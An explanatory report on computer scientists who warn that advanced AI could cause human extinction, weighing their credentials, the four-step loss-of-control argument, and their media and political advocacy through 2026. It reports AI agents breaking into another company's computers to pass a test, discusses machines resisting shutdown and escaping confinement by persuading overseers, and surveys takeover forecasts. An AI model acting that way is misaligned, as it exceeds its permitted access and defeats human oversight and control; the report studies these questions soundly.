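# Computer scientists who warn about advanced AI: credentials, advocacy and the media

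## What the warnings claim and who makes them

Since 2023, some well-known computer scientists have told the public that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life, and others of equal standing have denied it. Most people learn about the dispute from interviews or headlines. On 1 September 2026, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, appeared on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). The host, Nate Hagens, introduced him as a tenured expert with over 100 publications, and later told listeners that Yampolskiy puts the odds of AI eventually causing human extinction "north of ninety-nine percent". Listeners with no technical training can't check the reasoning behind such a number, so they have to decide how much to trust Yampolskiy.

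In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative recalled a lifetime of extinction warnings about nuclear war and the climate, admitted that he was no AI expert, and asked an AI system the question in his title. Readers can make progress on judging what a scientist's warning is worth as testimony without settling whether AI will kill everyone.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On the podcast, Yampolskiy uses the term only for extinction, and he uses "suffering risk" for futures in which people survive but wish they hadn't. Superintelligence means a machine that outperforms humans at practically all intellectual tasks, so a program that outperforms them only at predicting how proteins fold doesn't qualify. AI safety research is work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from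 systems that escape human control. Much of it deals with today's systems, and people can do it without thinking extinction is likely.

Yampolskiy's ninety-nine percent is a claim about what follows if somebody builds a superintelligence. When Hagens asked whether he had changed his odds, Yampolskiy answered that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He also thinks the leading companies are close to building one, so his claim is nearer to a plain forecast than it first appears. But a listener could accept either belief and reject the other.

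### The argument in four steps

Most of the warnings rest on the same chain of reasoning. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, explained it to American radio listeners with a well-worn story about a machine whose owners tell it to make paper clips. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. AI systems may come to surpass humans at practically all intellectual tasks, and may do so quickly if AI takes over the work of designing better AI (recursive self-improvement).
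2. Engineers can't reliably set the goals of such a system. They train it and then watch how it behaves; they don't write its aims in line by line.
3. Many different goals would favour gaining resources and resisting shutdown, since a machine that has more resources and stays switched on can achieve more of almost anything. The paper-clip machine strips the earth of iron ore and gets rid of the people who try to stop it, without any malice towards them.
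4. Once people have lost control of a system more capable than they are, they may never get it back.

Sceptics dispute all four, though not equally.

The disagreement over the first step is mostly about timing. *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* (Broad and Metz, 2026) quotes Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying "We are very far away." He would worry about an escaped virus long before an escaped AI. Older sceptics thought superintelligence was centuries off. That view now looks much weaker, because AI companies use AI to help train its successors, as Brumfiel reports, and Yampolskiy expects AI to start improving itself around 2027. Neither the current practice nor Yampolskiy's forecast shows that the process will continue until it produces superintelligence.

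Few people dispute the second step as a description of present systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for a way to pass their test. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Brumfiel that the agents clearly understood that nobody had intended this solution and "just did not seem to care". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, accepts that such things happen and bets that the companies can prevent every one of them in future. The disagreement is about whether engineers can repair the fault. Yampolskiy takes the extreme position that they never will, because safety would require a system that never makes a serious mistake, however capable it becomes. He compares this to a perpetual motion machine, but a law of physics forbids perpetual motion,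 while his claim rests on his own proofs. He says he has shown that the individual tools needed for control are impossible, and he is still publishing proofs to persuade the unconvinced. The four-step argument requires only the weaker claim that the methods will be unreliable when the first superintelligence arrives.

Critics say the third step attributes human drives to software. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute on the field's habit of using misleading anthropomorphic metaphors, such as "thinking" and "understanding", for very un-human processing. Her warning about language is fair, but the step doesn't depend on the metaphor. It concerns which actions serve a goal, and a chess program defends its king without fearing death. The Hugging Face break-in is only partial evidence for the step.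 It shows agents using means that nobody had authorised, but it doesn't show a system resisting shutdown, and Broad and Metz note that companies can still switch off a system that goes wrong.

The fourth step leaves a gap between losing control and everybody dying, which its defenders often pass over. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about the events in between. He and his colleagues examined three routes to extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate) and, according to the Los Angeles Times, concluded that each requires human action and that an actor would face serious obstacles even then. They also wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out". That caution seems right, because a confident denial would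 also need untestable assumptions.

A further objection is that the conclusion fails if any step in the argument fails. Someone who gives each of the four steps an even chance, supposing the earlier ones true, arrives at a probability of about 6 percent that all four are true (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), while someone who gives each step a 90 percent chance arrives at about 66 percent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI already does harm and that the danger grows with its capability. This is true, but present harms don't make the later steps any more likely. Their survey is a useful catalogue of objections, but it sorts them by the type of mistaken thinking that each supposedly involves, so it largely assumes that they are wrong.

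### Who the "AI experts" are

The press uses "AI expert" for people with very different jobs. The headline of Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* refers to the fears of "MIT researchers", but the article draws on contributors to *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine.

Machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data, the method behind current AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of extinction, and Andrew Ng, who has dismissed such worries because he considers the future too uncertain. Other computer scientists have spent their careers in different fields. Joseph Sifakis won computer science's highest prize for methods of checking that hardware and software do what their designers specified, and Martin Hellman is a cryptographer. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk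 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signature page lists them under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists", a distinction most newspapers would not make.

AI safety researchers work on the control problem in universities, non-profits and AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yampolskiy is also a safety researcher, with a background in cybersecurity. Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known of the field's self-taught theorists and has no degree. He helped found the institute that Bourgon now runs, and much of the debate's vocabulary comes from his circle.

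Only some company executives are scientists. The Center for AI Safety lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the AI scientists, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the other notables. Social scientists who study AI, such as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, know more about firms, jobs and institutions than about how neural networks work. Risk analysts such as Vermeer are somewhat similar. These groups overlap, and people move between them, so it is useful to ask what an "AI expert" works on.

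### What the academic markers are

Podcast hosts and newspapers cite a few kinds of academic credentials to vouch for the people they feature. These credentials have fairly definite meanings within academia. This report considers later whether any of them shows competence to judge an extinction risk.

Tenure is a permanent university post. In the United States, a university usually grants it after about six years, once colleagues and outside specialists have reviewed the candidate's work. The university can then dismiss the holder only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Tenure exists partly to protect people who say unpopular things. It applies to a post in a department and doesn't certify the holder's every opinion. A biography on the podcast Clearer Thinking gives Yampolskiy's rank as tenured associate professor of computer science and engineering. Hagens's phrase, "tenured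 AI expert", is not a university rank. An emeritus professor, such as Hinton at Toronto, has retired and kept the title, and may or may not still do research.

Peer review is the check a journal or conference makes before publishing a paper. The editors send the manuscript to a few specialists, who look for errors and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers rarely repeat the experiments. Interviews and open letters don't go through peer review.

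A citation count is the number of times other publications refer to someone's work. The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, combines output and citations in one number. It is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. If a researcher has six papers with 50, 18, 7, 5, 3 and 0 citations, four of them have at least four citations each, but there aren't five with at least five, so h is 4. A second researcher with three papers, cited 10,000, 40 and 2 times, has an h of only 2, although one of the papers may have changed the field. Steady output raises the index, and older researchers and those in crowded fields have an advantage. A bare count of publications, which Hagens gave his listeners, is less informative than either measure.

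The Association for Computing Machinery has given the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, every year since 1966 for contributions of lasting technical importance. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 award with Yann LeCun, who rejects their warnings. There is no Nobel Prize for computing, so Hinton's 2024 Nobel was in physics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared that year's chemistry prize for predicting protein structures. The Turing and Nobel committees reward past discoveries and do not assess a candidate's judgement about the future.

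### Warnings before 2010

Eminent people were making parts of the four-step argument long before AI posed much danger, and they addressed general audiences from the start. Alan Turing gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)* on a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel of academics discussed each week's presentation. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was making the first and last steps of the argument, but did not yet discuss goals.

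The mathematician Norbert Wiener contributed the warning about machines' goals. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), adapted from a lecture of December 1959, disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in. He cited a program that learned checkers (draughts) from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, beat the person who had programmed it. He also warned that machines act faster than people can follow, so by the time the owner sees an error it may be too late to switch off. He imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output until the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner. If people can't interfere once the machine has started, Wiener concluded, they must be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Freethink's *AI doomerism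 isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil", but in the published paper Wiener called them potentially dangerous, not evil.

Four months later *Science* printed a rebuttal by Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel knew the machine best, yet he drew the opposite conclusion from Wiener. The two largely agreed about what the program did but disagreed over whether a strategy its author never foresaw still counts as something he put in, and more skill at programming doesn't answer that question.

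The idea that machines might improve themselves comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in a paper that some catalogues date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also argued in the same paper that human survival depends on building the machine early. Two popular retellings, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, blur the warning by ending the sentence just before the proviso about control.

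By 2000, warnings were drawing attention partly because of who made them. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He wanted people to consider giving up some lines of research altogether, as Dixon (2000) reported in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had first alarmed Joy in conversation, replied that the warnings were not entirely new and had drawn so much attention because of Joy's credibility (Kurzweil, 2000). Joy had earned that credibility in software, but two of the three technologies he warned about belonged to other sciences.

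In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers gave a largely reassuring answer to such warnings. Eric Horvitz had commissioned the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng and Etzioni. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Its members still wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

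That calm came partly from the pace of the field, which AI scientists at the time called somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. Horvitz later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Etzioni, who sat on the same panel, was still telling reporters in September 2026 that the danger is very far away.

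## How computer scientists entered the public debate

Bart Selman recalled that the warnings of 2009 came from outside AI, and he was mostly right. The people who had developed the argument in most detail held no posts in computer science departments. Over the next 17 years several professors took it up, for different reasons and with different personal consequences, and in November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton presented it to the heads of government of the European Union.

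### Yudkowsky and Soares, outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. By his own later account, he at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also see what was right and do it. He dropped that assumption within a few years and has since worked on how to give a machine goals that people would still endorse once it had become powerful. He wrote mostly for websites but occasionally published elsewhere, including a chapter in the 2008 academic volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Nate Soares, a software engineer, left Google for the institute in 2014 and began running it in 2015. He and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

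Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had an academic career to lose, though Soares gave up a well-paid job. Working outside academia left Yudkowsky obscure. He had no degree, no academic post and few journal papers, so computer scientists had no professional reason to answer him. He also rarely faced a referee who could make him fix a weak step in an argument before publishing it.

Their ideas reached academics partly through the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig. A commenter on LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, noted in a thread on AI value alignment that the 2009 edition mentions Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro, who had taught computer science at the University of Illinois, published the best-known early version of the argument's third step, on self-protection and resources, in 2008. Students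 could therefore find these ideas in the textbook the same year the AAAI panel advised calm.

Russell also drew on sources older than MIRI for his argument. In a set of slides that MIRI hosts, he restates Omohundro's point in two lines, but first he cites King Midas and Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning to be sure of the purpose we put into a machine. Wiener's warning was in the scientific literature before Yudkowsky was born.

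### Stuart Russell, the textbook author

Russell took the subject to readers of *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, in an article written with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) took a new Hollywood film about a superintelligent computer as its starting point and warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Its list of signs of rapid progress now looks thin: self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri.

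Hawking and colleagues also complained that "little serious research is devoted to these issues outside small non-profit institutes", and named four: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute reproduced the sentence on its website. Hawking and colleagues had some stake in the complaint. Moss (2014), announcing the article on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Centre's advisory board. Tegmark had also just co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The biographical notes under the article gave the three men's posts and distinctions but mentioned neither the board seats nor Tegmark's role as co-founder, so readers could have mistaken them for outsiders. An advisory seat is, however, a weak motive for raising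 an alarm.

In November of that year Russell set out the reasoning on his own in *Of myths and moonshine*, written for the website Edge.org (Russell, 2014). He was worried about "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted. A high-quality decision in this sense is one that scores well on the goal the designer specified, which may be the wrong one. Russell gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

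A system whose only objective is to shorten a hospital's waiting times might also control the length of each consultation. Shorter consultations cut the queue, and nothing in the objective counts against them, so the system would cut them to a minute. Changing a variable that didn't affect waiting times wouldn't help it meet that objective, but in a hospital or an economy most things affect most other things.

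The Oxford institute told its readers that Russell was describing the institute's own position in this passage. This suggests that his support was valuable to the small institute, which could now cite a Berkeley professor who had reached its conclusion using the ordinary vocabulary of his field.

His book *Human Compatible* did the same on a larger scale in October 2019. In a *New York Times* article that month, excerpted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he again began by setting aside Hollywood's hate-filled robots. He wrote that the danger comes from machines that look further ahead than people can and carry out the objectives people give them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) argued, half jokingly, that the book mattered partly as an object, "crystallized proof" that leading researchers now took AI safety seriously enough to publish on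 it at length. *Superintelligence* (2014) had already filled that role, but its author, Nick Bostrom, was a philosopher. The difference in background matters because a second book on the same theme adds little evidence unless its author has checked the argument with knowledge the previous author lacked.

Earlier editions of Russell's own textbook taught students to build machines that maximise a fixed objective, an approach he later called a mistake for very capable systems. He proposed instead a machine that doesn't know exactly what people want. His slides on the Future of Life Institute's website describe a machine that starts with many hypotheses about human preferences, assigns each a probability, and acts cautiously because any of its guesses may be badly wrong. He lists the difficulties, which are that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values differ.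 Still, he thought his colleagues could solve the problem, and he gives as a reason for optimism the vast record of human behaviour from which a machine could learn.

His permanent chair protected his job, but he still risked ridicule from his colleagues. He answered it with a story from nuclear physics, which appears in both sets of slides. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent sceptic can be wrong overnight, but not how often that happens, because people don't tell stories about the sceptics who turned out to be right.

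Russell then gained official platforms. The Carnegie Council (2020) interviewed him about driverless cars and autonomous weapons as well as the end of the world. The BBC chose him to give its four Reith Lectures in 2021, and he again spent much of the time on weapons and jobs. Since February 2025, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads, has held conferences in Paris. He also still corrects other people's accounts of the subject. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports that Russell objected to one of Gardels's essays as a straw man of what alignment (fitting a machine's goals to human ones) means to the people who work on it.

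### Roman Yampolskiy, the early specialist

Yampolskiy came from computer security, where people assume that somebody will attack a system and that the defence will sometimes fail. He founded the Cybersecurity Lab at the University of Louisville, and his early work on advanced AI treated it as a dangerous program that researchers would want to examine without letting it out. Specialists call this boxing. Analysts do it with a computer virus by running it on a machine cut off from the internet and watching what it does. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that he thinks the method fails for a very capable AI because anyone who reads the program's output opens a channel to the outside, which the program can use to trick or persuade the reader.

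After the Hugging Face break-in, he told Nate Hagens that his 2012 paper on confinement was "about how AI will escape from any confinement environments" and that its prediction was "spot on". Later in the interview he described the work more modestly, as a set of precautions that make a system "safer, not safe" and buy time. The modest description is closer to the paper, which proposed a more secure box in the hope of delaying the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also far from superintelligent. Their escape shows that a leading company can build a box badly, which isn't enough to support his broader claim that AI will escape from any box.

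Like Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy started out more hopeful than he is now. He said on Clearer Thinking in March 2021 that he had begun "with a lot of belief that it can be done", and in 2026 he told Hagens that it took him almost a decade to conclude otherwise, which is consistent with his first papers on the subject dating from about 2011. He concluded that people are either unsafe or not in control under every possible arrangement. If the machine obeys direct orders, it may follow the words of an order but miss the intention, like the genie in old stories. If it acts as an ideal adviser that knows what is good for people and decides for them, people are no longer in control. Between these extremes, the machine consults its owners but also supplies the facts on which they decide, so it can steer them.

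Yampolskiy's adviser case shows that people would have given up control, perhaps permanently. That is a serious loss, but the case doesn't show that they would come to harm. A patient under anaesthetic isn't in control of the surgeon either, and most patients accept that because they have good reason to trust the surgeon. To show harm, Yampolskiy needs his separate claim that nobody can build an adviser worth trusting.

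He also wrote about less speculative matters, including a series of papers that collect AI accidents and others about people who design harmful AI on purpose. He told Clearer Thinking that such deliberate design was the hardest problem of all. The change in his views shows in his books, *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* (2015) and *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). By 2024 he was reaching far more people through long podcast interviews than through either book.

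Hagens introduced Yampolskiy in 2026 as "the actual originator" of AI safety. That overstates it, because Yudkowsky's institute was already a decade old when Yampolskiy began. He has a better claim to the name, as he used "AI safety engineering" in the title of a 2011 conference paper. Tenure protected his job, so the main risk he ran was that other computer scientists would think his specialty odd or pointless. He says some colleagues tell him it's obvious that no software is safe, while others say AI will help make AI safe when the time comes. He told Hagens that there is "no really counterargument so far", though the second response is a counterargument, even if a weak one. He also said, after Hagens had read out his academic record, that people without technical training seem to have more common sense about the problem than experts, who tend to ask for more grant money.

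### Geoffrey Hinton, the founder who changed his mind

Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and for the next ten years he was both an executive there and a professor at Toronto. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned. Hinton wrote on Twitter that day that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75, and he told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Later accounts often merge his alarm with his resignation. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), for example, attributes his departure to his warnings.

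Geoffrey Hinton, whom newspapers describe as the scientist who changed his mind about AI, mainly changed his estimate of when human-level machines would arrive. He already saw a danger in 2015, when he told Nick Bostrom at a meeting in London that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, according to a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. But he did not expect a human-level machine before 2070, and he kept working because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". By May 2023 he no longer believed that such a machine was decades away.

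His new reason was a comparison between digital computers and brains, which he set out in a talk in Cambridge that month and Yoshua Bengio has summarised. Many copies of one digital model can run at once, each learning from different data, and then share exactly what they have learned. People can't copy the state of one brain into another, so they have to talk, and speech carries only about 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) at 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years. A fast data link between computers could send it in under three minutes.

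The comparison is slightly too favorable to the machines, because a good sentence conveys a conclusion, not the state of the speaker's brain. It is still a reason to think that machines that reached the human level would surpass it. This supports the first of the four steps but has no bearing on whether such machines would want anything dangerous. On that question, Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* interview from November 2026, reports that his 2023 warning was conditional: there would be trouble if these systems came to focus on gaining more control.

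Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield in October 2024, which gave him a title that journalists everywhere recognise. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that the press now routinely attaches it to his name, along with the nickname "Godfather of AI". He used his speech at the Nobel banquet to repeat his warning about AI. In a documentary that Știrile ProTV quotes, he says his reputation makes him a spokesman and he feels a duty to use it to the full. The same article credits him with formulating the idea of the neural network in the 1970s, although other scientists had published it in the 1940s.

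### Yoshua Bengio, who had read the argument and looked away

Bengio, a leading researcher, knew Russell's argument for years before he acted on it, and his account is especially useful because he wrote it within months of doing so. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from the summer of 2023, he recalls reading Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published. He writes that he understood the reasoning but hadn't digested what it meant for him and his career, and that he went on "looking the other way".

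He lists the reasons he had at the time. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries off. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent for anyone to feel threatened by them. Society would gain large benefits long before any danger arose. Nobody could design safety measures for the dangerous systems yet, because those systems would probably work quite differently from current ones. All but one of these reasons depend on the long timetable, and the benefits argument also depends largely on it.

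OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed expectations about when human-level AI would arrive. TIME described Bengio's response as "visceral". By his own account, he first looked for its failures and was reassured to find some, and its command of language impressed him only over the next month or two. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned better, although OpenAI had probably changed little apart from adding computing power and data. Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new way to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main ability he thought they lacked. For these reasons, he cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

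An outsider couldn't have had that last piece of evidence. A researcher who knows what current systems lack, and is making progress on adding it, has better grounds for a forecast than somebody who has only used the product. His views on controlling such systems, however, drew on other people's work, some of it from the circle around Yudkowsky. He writes that he started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

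Bengio had already signed the open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 when he wrote *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. In it, he says he wanted to clarify the case for concern partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He adds that he isn't an expert in ethics.

Bengio described the burden as mostly psychological. A scientist who has built his identity on useful work doesn't want to learn that it may be destructive, and Bengio suspects that this leads many colleagues to look for reassuring arguments. He wrote the essay partly to correct the BBC, which had reported in a headline on 31 May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said so to anyone. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people inside the field. His explanation of his colleagues' calm is plausible, but a sceptic could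 answer that sounding an alarm also appeals to a scientist near the top of his profession. Bengio allows for this when he includes himself among those whose thinking may be biased.

He also draws on the history of nuclear physics, and does so more effectively than Russell. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought that a chain reaction had perhaps a 10 percent chance of working, and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Fermi was being cautious about a scientific claim, while Szilard was being cautious about a decision. This distinction explains how Bengio could tell scientists to avoid claims they can't support and, in the same essay, call for major changes in how the world develops AI.

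Bengio then changed what he worked on. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned him to chair a review of the evidence on advanced AI. It became the International AI Safety Report, which was published in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In April 2025 he gave a TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (Bengio, 2025), which begins with his small son learning to read from letter blocks. Two months later he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that aims to build what he calls a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He hopes that such a system could also act as a check on AI agents that do have goals. If it works, the third step of the argument will not apply to at least one kind of machine. It is unclear whether anyone would choose such a system over an agent that carries out tasks.

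### From science fiction to official invitations

Advances in AI explain much of the change after 2014, but not why all of these scientists spoke out. Hinton and Bengio did so when systems began to do things they had thought were decades away. Russell and Yampolskiy had made their case when the best examples available were Siri and a program that had won a quiz show, so they can't have been reacting to dangerous machines. They had reasoned from how such systems work, and they took a greater risk of looking foolish than Hinton and Bengio did.

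The subject's reputation changed more slowly. In 2014 and again in 2019, Russell had to begin by separating his concerns from Hollywood's, which shows that he expected readers to confuse them. Celebrities helped. Scientific American asked why Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were all speaking out about intelligent machines, and found that all three were responding to an initiative by Tegmark. Each eminent convert then made it easier for the next to take the same position. It counts for something that the argument persuaded four professors, but they didn't arrive at it separately. Russell's textbook cites Yudkowsky and Omohundro, Bengio read Russell, and Bengio's essay relies on Hinton for the claim that superhuman machines will follow human-level ones.

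Some of the old mockery persists. Hinton told the *Guardian* that he isn't a doomer, according to Știrile ProTV. Siobhan Kennedy's article for Channel 4 News, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), takes the warnings seriously but still calls the head of Anthropic "Doomer Dario".

American senators began to ask for briefings in 2023. The Senate AI Working Group records three educational sessions that summer and nine forums with invited experts that autumn. The last of the summer sessions was the first classified briefing for all senators on AI alone. Bengio testified in July. The title of his testimony, as given in TWIML AI's *AI Sentience, Agency and Catastrophic Risk with Yoshua Bengio*, refers to threats to "democracy, society and national security" but not to extinction. By December senators were hearing experts on "doomsday scenarios", a phrase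 that Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) put in quotation marks.

Hinton spoke at a briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was inviting colleagues from both parties to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the other speakers as Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the break-in. HuffPost Greece notes that because it was a briefing rather than a hearing, nobody took minutes or gave evidence under oath. Almost all the attendees were Democrats. The only Republican was John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS, in *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026).

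Hinton's answer about how long Congress had to act was reported around the world: "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit reports that he said it in the closed meeting, while SBS and HuffPost Greece report that he said it to reporters afterwards, which is more likely, since reporters heard it. The public therefore knows what Hinton told journalists that evening but only fragments of what he told the legislators. He gave journalists two reasons for the figure: AI is now designing better AI, and researchers who used to expect superintelligence in 30 or 50 years now say "only a few years". The second reason is a report of other people's forecasts, and neither reason supports one year in particular.

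He also called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl". By November, he was telling the *Guardian* that it was comparable to Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, and that an AI equivalent of Chernobyl would come in the near future. The later comparison is better, because that accident frightened the public and changed the nuclear industry without any confirmed deaths from radiation.

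Senators of both parties came out alarmed. Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a separate and superior species would deserve serious attention, and that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. Elizabeth Warren spoke of the last few minutes in which people could still get meaningful control of AI agents. Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Hinton probably shouldn't be credited with more than this. Semafor had reported the week before that Ted Cruz was working with Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic risks, and SBS traces the revived interest in regulation to the break-in. A bill Kennedy sponsored to keep AI agents under human control with a "kill switch" stalled when his fellow Republican Rand Paul refused to let it through without a vote.

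Two months later Hinton publicized a warning from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At a lecture series in Toronto named after Hinton, held from 9 to 11 November, Christiano spoke about the chance of AI systems taking over from people within three years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that he put the odds at about even if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. Hinton called it terrifying that this might happen within 18 months, and said he would tell a group of government leaders on Friday and see how they reacted. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) adds that Hinton had earlier estimated that machines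 would overtake human intelligence in ten years.

European Union leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for the bloc's first AI summit (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote in his invitation that the discussion with Hinton would cover fundamental rights, the protection of children, democratic institutions, market concentration and security, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Голова Євроради запросив європейських лідерів на неформальний саміт ЄС з питань ШІ*. The leaders had not asked to hear about extinction, and before Hinton they would hear from Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, on how Europe could compete.

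LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* describes Hinton's "stark message" to political leaders about AI's potential to destroy the world, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that he had spoken of "runaway AI". The discussion then moved to testing AI products before release, as governments already do with medicines. Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, told reporters that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation but had "made very clear" that he was a scientist and not a policy expert.

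## Credentials and expertise: who is qualified to judge the risk

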